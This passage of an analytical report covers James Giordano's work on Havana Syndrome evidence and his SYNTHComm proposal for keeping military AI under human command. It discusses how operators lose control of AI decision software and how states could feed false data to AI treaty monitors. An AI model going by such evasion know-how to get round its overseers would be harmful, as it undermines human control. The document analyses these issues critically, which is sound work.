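There is less evidence that such a device can cause lasting illness. Lin told CNN that symptoms as severe as those in Havana would have required very intense exposure. Giordano cited the microwaves that the Soviet Union aimed at the US embassy in Moscow during the Cold War, but these are a weak precedent for injury. Mothershead and colleagues describe a 1978 study that compared more than 1,800 employees there with more than 2,500 at other Eastern European posts and found no notable difference in death rates. The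 Moscow beam was weak and lasted for years, so the study cannot rule out harm from a brief, intense one.

The medical evidence from Havana is mixed. Michael Hoffer, a balance specialist at the University of Miami, told CNN that all 25 of the officials sent to him had significant damage to their sense of balance. Doctors had referred them because they were ill, so the figure does not show how common the damage was among embassy staff. A University of Pennsylvania team used advanced scans and found differences between patients' brains and those of healthy people, but such comparisons cannot show when the differences arose.

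Mitchell Valdés-Sosa, who led the Cuban government's expert panel, argued that the symptoms are common in many disorders and that worry can amplify them. His panel found ordinary explanations for the cases it studied, including that of a Canadian diver with a damaged ear. But the panel never examined the American patients, and its government had an obvious interest in the result.

### Crickets and microwaves

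Two expert groups that advised the US government appear to contradict each other. JASON, a group of scientists who advise on defense, studied recordings made in Havana. According to Mothershead and colleagues, JASON reported in 2018 that the most likely source was a short-tailed cricket, and attributed eight of the original 21 cases to cricket noise. JASON also thought it highly unlikely that pulsed radio energy had produced both the recordings and the sounds in people's heads.

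A committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine focused on the patients. In 2020 it judged directed, pulsed radio-frequency energy, which can include microwaves, the most plausible explanation, especially for people whose symptoms began suddenly with a sound and pressure in the head. It thought infection, stress or head injury could also cause the longer-lasting symptoms. The committee worked from incomplete records because the government withheld some information.

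Both groups could be right. A microphone would not pick up a sound that microwaves had created inside someone's head, so recordings of crickets do not rule out an attack, but they are not evidence for one either. The committee's members also worked by comparing possible causes, so their conclusion supports Giordano's reasoning more than it confirms his answer. Neither he nor the committee had a device or a measurement of the energy.

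### The withdrawn intelligence assessments

Intelligence agencies had to judge both what was medically possible and whether a foreign government was responsible. In 2022 an expert panel working for them said that pulsed electromagnetic energy could "plausibly" explain some cases. But in a 2023 assessment, analysts could not link any case to a foreign adversary and considered a campaign against Americans unlikely. In an update dated December 2024 and published the next month, they again rated a foreign cause very unlikely, although an official said they could not rule it out in a small number of cases.

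Regenstein (2024) makes the opposing case in *Havana Syndrome*, citing press reports that phone location data placed Russian agents near CIA officers who fell ill in Poland, Georgia, Australia and Taiwan. These cases all occurred outside Havana, and other officials told reporters that they had no hard evidence of an attack.

Republicans in Congress attacked the assessments. In the House Intelligence Committee's *Turner and Crawford Respond to Biden Administration Covering Up Truth* (2025), the committee's chairman said the update continued a cover-up. On June 11, 2026, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard withdrew both documents. The committee's *Chairman Crawford Statement on Director Gabbard's Recall* (2026) confirms the withdrawal, as does The Washington Times (2026), which quotes an official from her office.

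In a memo, Gabbard's office accused the analysts of leaving out relevant intelligence, suppressing other views and relying on an ethically flawed medical study, Lillis reports in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about 'Havana Syndrome'*. The director of the National Institutes of Health also said the 2023 assessment misrepresented his agency's research, according to New India Abroad's *NIH chief Bhattacharya welcomes retraction of Havana Syndrome assessment*.

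These are serious complaints about how the analysts worked, but they do not show that an attack took place. Lillis also reports that William Burns, the CIA director under President Biden, at first expected to find Russia responsible and gradually changed his mind. That counts against the idea that everyone involved wanted a skeptical answer. However, the Biden administration secretly spent more than $10 million on a device that emits pulsed radio waves and contains some Russian parts. The purchase strengthens the case that a weapon is possible, but it does not show that there was one in Havana.

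In July 2026 the Department of Defense renamed its team on the incidents the Directed Energy Bio-Effects team. The new name suggests that directed energy caused the incidents, but the press release, *Department of War Establishes the Directed Energy Bio-Effects Cross-Functional Team*, gives no evidence for this. The release also announced nearly $3 million in compensation, which the department described as the first payments by any administration under the HAVANA Act of 2021. However, Mothershead and colleagues report that the State Department had authorized payments by August 2022.

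Michael Rey and Oriana Zill de Granados, producers of the CBS program *60 Minutes*, argue in a new book that a foreign adversary used a directed-energy weapon and that parts of the US government hid the evidence. They discussed the book in a WJCT News interview, *'The Havana Syndrome' authors detail mysterious attacks on U.S. diplomats and spies* (2026). As of early December 2026, the government has withdrawn its skeptical assessments but does not appear to have published a replacement. Giordano's explanation remains possible, but nobody has publicly proved it.

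### A questionnaire for symptoms

Doctors at different hospitals examined the Havana patients in different ways, often long after they fell ill. *Evaluating Anomalous Health Incidents of the Havana Syndrome* (Giordano, 2025) proposes a standard questionnaire to make future cases easier to compare. Giordano modeled it partly on the McGill Pain Questionnaire, in which patients choose words to describe their pain and rate its intensity. His version would cover sensations, thinking and mood, daily functioning, timing and the circumstances of the incident. Doctors would check the answers against brain scans and other physical measurements.

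The idea draws on pain research, his early field. It would improve on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's definition for the original cases, which sorted patients by whether and when they had certain symptoms. He describes the method as neutral about the cause, which matters because his own view of the cause is well known.

A questionnaire would be of limited use for the first patients, who have had years to read about microwaves and compare their stories. New patients would be better subjects if doctors reached them early. Marschner (2026) reported in October, in *Un mal mystérieux frappe de nouveaux responsables américains*, that Walter Reed, a military hospital near Washington, had been treating at least six new suspected cases since the summer. Even with these patients, a questionnaire could show only whether their symptoms form a consistent pattern. To identify a weapon,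 investigators would also need physical evidence, such as a device or a reading taken during an incident.

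## The National Defense University and proposals for military AI

### Posts since 2025

No public source gives the date Giordano joined NDU, but it was probably between February 2025, when he still worked at Georgetown, and July of that year. He may have worked at both universities for a time. His earliest dated essay for the Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS), NDU's research arm, is *Bold New Bioweapons*, from July 21, 2025. INSS's *Strategic Insights* page lists five others by him below it, so those are probably older.

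In September 2025 Giordano signed his essays as director of the Center for Disruptive Technology and Future Warfare. According to INSS, the center's staff study how US forces could use AI, biotechnology, directed energy, autonomous machines and quantum devices, and how to defend against them.

By April 2026, Giordano headed a different INSS center, the Center for Strategic Deterrence and Weapons of Mass Destruction Studies. An older copy of the center's page lists Brendan Melley as director and includes research from December 11, 2025, so Giordano took over after that date. His new byline also called him "program lead" for disruptive technology, which the center's page now lists among its subjects. INSS may have merged his earlier center into this one, although the earlier center's page still lists him as director.

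By June 5, 2026, he was also special advisor to the Assistant Secretary of War responsible for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters, according to his byline in *Cognitive Warfare at the Crossroads* (2026). (The Department of Defense has called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) That official leads policy on nuclear deterrence and on defense against such weapons, according to the Department of War's *Assistant Secretary of War for Nuclear Deterrence, Chemical and Biological Defense Policy*. In August his byline changed to "NDU Special Advisor" to the same office, which suggests he advises it as an NDU employee. None of these sources describes his work there.

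His NDU essays on AI carry a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and not those of the government, the department or the university. His main proposal in them, SYNTHComm, is therefore not military doctrine.

### The trouble with "the loop"

SYNTHComm, short for synthesized command, is a proposal for keeping military AI under human authority. Giordano developed it with Elise Annett, who worked in institutional research at NDU when they began publishing on it and is now a research fellow in his program.

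Officials usually describe human control of AI in terms of a "loop", meaning the steps by which a system reaches a decision. A human in the loop approves each important action, a human on the loop watches and can step in, and a human out of the loop takes no part. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, argues that these terms are too vague to govern anything. DiNapoli gives the example of a driver using adaptive cruise control, who is in the loop if the decision is where the car goes, but only on the loop if it is how closely to follow the car ahead. The Air Force will have the same difficulty with its planned "loyal wingman" drones, which take general instructions from the pilot of a nearby jet. The terms also set no minimum for how much the human must understand or contribute.

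Annett and Giordano make a similar complaint in the first part of *Losing the Loop*, published on April 21, 2026. They describe how people can lose control while formally keeping it. The software sorts the data, ranks the options and leaves the officer little time to choose among them. As it proves fast and reliable, people question it less. They may then use the same data to judge whether an operation worked, which can seem to confirm an early error.

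Suppose a commander sends armed drones to stop enemy vehicles from crossing a river, but wants the bridge left standing for her own troops. Software sets the drones' routes and ranks the vehicles by how dangerous they look. It then sends an officer a request to approve a strike on one truck. He can refuse, but he never sees the vehicles it ranked low, and the drones may no longer be in position to do anything else.

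### From human approval to built-in intent

Annett and Giordano have published several versions of their answer. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), they argue that autonomy belongs to particular functions, not to a whole system. An AI system could have more freedom to gather intelligence or classify sensor data. Designating and attacking a target "would demand immediate human evaluation and approval", so the drones in the example would have to wait for the officer.

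This September 2025 version has three further requirements:

- Performance standards would cover the accuracy of the system's inferences, its speed, how well it adapts and recovers, and whether people can trace its decisions.
- Correction mechanisms would include error detection and a way to cut off the mission. Any fault would have to produce a signal that a human could recognize in time to act on it.
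- Oversight would have three layers. Designers would write the basic logic, commanders would set the mission's limits, and supervisors in the field could override the system while it ran.

They accept that human approval takes time, but argue that the delay allows better judgment, because only humans can weigh whether the harm to civilians is out of proportion to the military gain.

In the second part of *Losing the Loop* (2026), dated April 27, they divide autonomy into five levels:

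| Level | What the AI does | What the human does | Main risk | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Finds patterns and makes recommendations | Decides directly | Overconfidence in the data | Check the outputs |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and predicts results | Decides, partly relying on the AI | Considering too few options | Question the AI's assumptions |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | Watches and intervenes | Passive monitoring | Set points for intervention and review |
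| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within a defined mission | Designs and authorizes beforehand | Unclear responsibility | Build in ethical limits and accountability |
| 5. High | Directs itself in complex settings | Oversees strategy from a distance | Escalation and loss of command | Test before use and limit use by doctrine |

Commanders would require more human involvement in high-risk missions and could allow more autonomy, with safeguards, in urgent ones. But many of the hardest cases are both high-risk and urgent, such as when missiles approach a ship from the direction of a busy airport, and the two criteria then conflict. Annett and Giordano call for human checkpoints at "defined escalation thresholds", but they do not define the thresholds.

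In May they went further in *Synthesized Command & Control*, published in Breaking Defense, calling the rule that no machine may use lethal force without human approval "as obvious as it is wrong". They argue that by the time a human reviews a decision, the software has already narrowed the choice, and that requiring approval at every earlier step would remove the speed that makes the software useful. They propose building the commander's intent into the software beforehand, as limits and weights that shape every automated decision.

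### The formula

The May article expresses this idea as a formula like those engineers use for sound. A sound is a mixture of slow vibrations (bass) and fast ones (treble), and an equalizer turns each up or down. Annett and Giordano treat the behavior of an AI system as a similar mixture. The slow components, which include the commander's intent and policy limits, seldom change. The fast components are reactions to local events.

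A(f) is the system's activity at frequency f, W(f) is the weight that its designers and commanders give to that frequency, and S(f) is the resulting behavior. Annett and Giordano write of applying W(f) to A(f). If that means multiplication, as in an equalizer, the formula is:

S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

The numbers below are invented, and apply the formula to the drones at the bridge:

| Situation | Component | A(f) | W(f) | S(f) |
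|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians nearby | Slow: commander's intent | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Civilians nearby | Fast: local reaction | 8 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Drones under fire | Slow: commander's intent | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Drones under fire | Fast: local reaction | 8 | 1.5 | 12 |

Without weighting, the drones' reactions (8) would outweigh the commander's intent (6). When civilians are nearby, the weighting cuts the reactions to 2, so the commander's intent outweighs them. When the drones come under fire, the weighting raises the reactions to 12 so that the drones can dodge and shoot back quickly.

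The example also shows two weaknesses. First, a weight makes an action less likely or less forceful, but an order not to destroy the bridge should rule the action out. Annett and Giordano also mention "structured constraints", which could serve as absolute limits, but the formula doesn't show how these would work. Second, speed is an unreliable guide to whether behavior is obedient or reckless. If children run onto the bridge, the drones need to react at once, and a low weight on fast reactions could stop them from holding fire. A faulty sensor that always mistakes ambulances for trucks would be a slow component, and the weighting might preserve it.

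The caption to the article's diagram defines the symbols differently from the main text. In the caption, S(f) stands for "supervisory constraints" rather than the system's final behavior, and frequency measures how much battlefield conditions vary rather than how quickly parts of the behavior change. The caption also describes influence shifting from supervisors to the AI as conditions become more changeable. By that account, human control would weaken in the most chaotic moments, when the main text would let commanders turn down the system's reactions. An engineer would need to know which definitions to use before writing any code.

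Annett and Giordano report that they are adding fuzzy logic, a kind of mathematics in which a statement can be partly true. Authority could then be divided, for example, 70% human and 30% machine, though whether a drone fires would still be a yes-or-no decision.

They do not appear to have published a test of SYNTHComm, even in simulation. INSS announced two journal articles on it in the summer of 2026 and describes both as frameworks. One is Annett and Giordano's *AI Versus AI* (2026), which may reflect some of their earliest thinking, since in September 2025 they had cited it as forthcoming in a different journal. The other, *A Framework for Adaptive Human-AI Teaming in Military Contexts* (2026), which they wrote with the research intern John Murray, assigns roles to commanders, staff and AI at each stage of the Army's standard planning process. A useful first test would be to give the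 same simulated mission to officers with and without SYNTHComm and count how often each group struck something the commander wanted spared.

### Whether the versions agree

In all the versions, humans should remain responsible and designers should build limits into the software. The versions differ on whether the drone at the bridge must wait for an officer before it fires. In the September 2025 version it must, and in the April 2026 version it depends on the level of autonomy. The May version seems to let it fire without waiting, because Annett and Giordano want intent in the software "instead of requiring an automated process to halt" for human input.

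In August, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) returned to the subject of human approval in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*. They use the military strategist John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. AI systems would observe, orient and act at their own speed, within limits that a human sets and supervises, but the human would take direct control at the decision stage. Murray and his co-authors call giving up accountability for the use of force in return for speed "an unacceptable exchange".

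The August version is the most convincing. It keeps the May article's built-in limits, which address the problem of software having already narrowed the choices, and again requires an officer to approve the final strike. It also brings back some of the delay that the May article was meant to avoid. Annett and Giordano do not explain why they changed their position on final approval.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

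Part of Annett and Giordano's case for SYNTHComm depends on Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. In April 2026 they wrote that the directive "mandates human involvement in all operational engagement(s)" of AI-based systems. In May they wrote that it requires human involvement whenever AI uses lethal force but gives no doctrine for achieving this.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is less strict than that. It requires designers to make weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That judgment can come before the attack, when a commander decides to activate the weapon. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It also applies only to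 weapons, not to all military AI. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) likewise says that the promise, common among defense officials, that a human will always be in the loop "is not now, nor has it ever been" department policy.

The September version of SYNTHComm would be stricter than the current directive, which does not require a human in every engagement. The May version is closer to existing policy than Annett and Giordano suggest, because the department already relies heavily on design, testing and senior review before fielding a weapon. DiNapoli argues that the department already applies, in effect, a standard of meaningful human control, though in a disjointed way. Annett and Giordano are still right that the word "appropriate" gives an officer little guidance.

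The directive may soon change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the military to adopt AI faster and the Pentagon to update the policy, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The order set a 90-day deadline and called for annual reviews, Small Wars Journal (2026) reports. Annett and Giordano had recommended a review every two to three years and a common vocabulary for the US military, its allies and its suppliers. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* also argues for updating the terms. But Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid revision could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline.

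### Putting intent into code

A commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose. It is meant to let subordinates act sensibly when the plan fails, so it leaves much unsaid. A lieutenant who knows that a bridge must stand so that friendly troops can cross tomorrow would understand that a cracked railing doesn't matter, and that the bridge matters less if the crossing is canceled. Software that gives a high weight to "protect the bridge" would account for neither unless someone had programmed it to.

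Annett and Giordano recognized the difficulty in September 2025, writing that AI systems "cannot yet accurately interpret intent". In May they proposed that people interpret intent beforehand, by turning it into limits, weights and rules that vary with the situation. This gives the commander time to think and lets others check her choices before anyone is in danger. But she can do this only for situations she foresees, and commanders need a statement of intent mostly for the unexpected. A language model could read the order as she wrote it, but she would then have to trust the model's reading, which the weights were supposed to avoid.

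Their strongest reply would draw on their other versions. Supervisors who can override the system, as in September 2025, or a human who makes the final decision, as in August 2026, could handle some surprises. Built-in intent is therefore more plausible as an addition to human approval than as a replacement for it.

### Who answers for an error

If a drone mistakes an ambulance for an enemy truck and destroys it, the fault may lie with the designer who wrote the logic, the commander who set the weights or the supervisor who did not intervene. Annett and Giordano argue that all three form an "accountability chain", and that the system should record its decisions and its operators' actions. In May they added that commanders are responsible for how the system is configured as well as for individual orders.

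If the record showed that the supervisor ignored a clear warning, investigators would know whom to question. It would help less if everyone did their job competently and their combined work still failed. A commander could then have to answer for code she cannot read, while each of the others points to someone else. Annett and Giordano's table lists unclear responsibility as the main risk at the fourth level of autonomy.

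Others have found no easy solution. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a study of how people and AI can share decisions, identifies an unavoidable trade-off between responsibility and explainability. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) says Directive 3000.09 does not adequately address concerns about accountability. Trump's June order makes commanders personally accountable for some obligations, but those Small Wars Journal lists concern censorship, ideological bias and unauthorized surveillance, not mistaken strikes. SYNTHComm would be stronger if it made one person accountable for each mission and let that person refuse a system they did not understand.

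### AI and the Biological Weapons Convention

Giordano has also written about using AI to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead work on an AI system to verify compliance. Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026), in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, support the idea if the systems are purpose-built, outsiders can audit them, and humans decide whether a state has broken the treaty. They write that AI could search research papers, purchasing networks and satellite images for signs of a weapons program, such as a vaccine plant buying far more equipment than its output requires.

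The same technology could help a state cheat. DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a government that can model what monitors detect can design a germ, or a way of producing it, to avoid detection. It could also make an attack resemble a natural outbreak, or feed false health data into the monitoring system. The false data could hide a real outbreak, cause panic about an imaginary one or frame a rival for breaking the treaty.

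They recommend AI that checks genetic material for signs of deliberate design, exercises in which one team tries to fool the monitors, and international standards for the data and models. These precautions are sensible, but most would need states' agreement. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that AI cannot create a verification system that the treaty's members have not accepted, though it could build trust by helping them compare information.

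DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano acknowledge that governments may refuse to take part because they fear spying. But they also want to connect public health networks with defense intelligence, so that analysts can check one against the other. These checks could catch some false data, but a health ministry that expects a foreign military to read its outbreak reports has a reason to send fewer.
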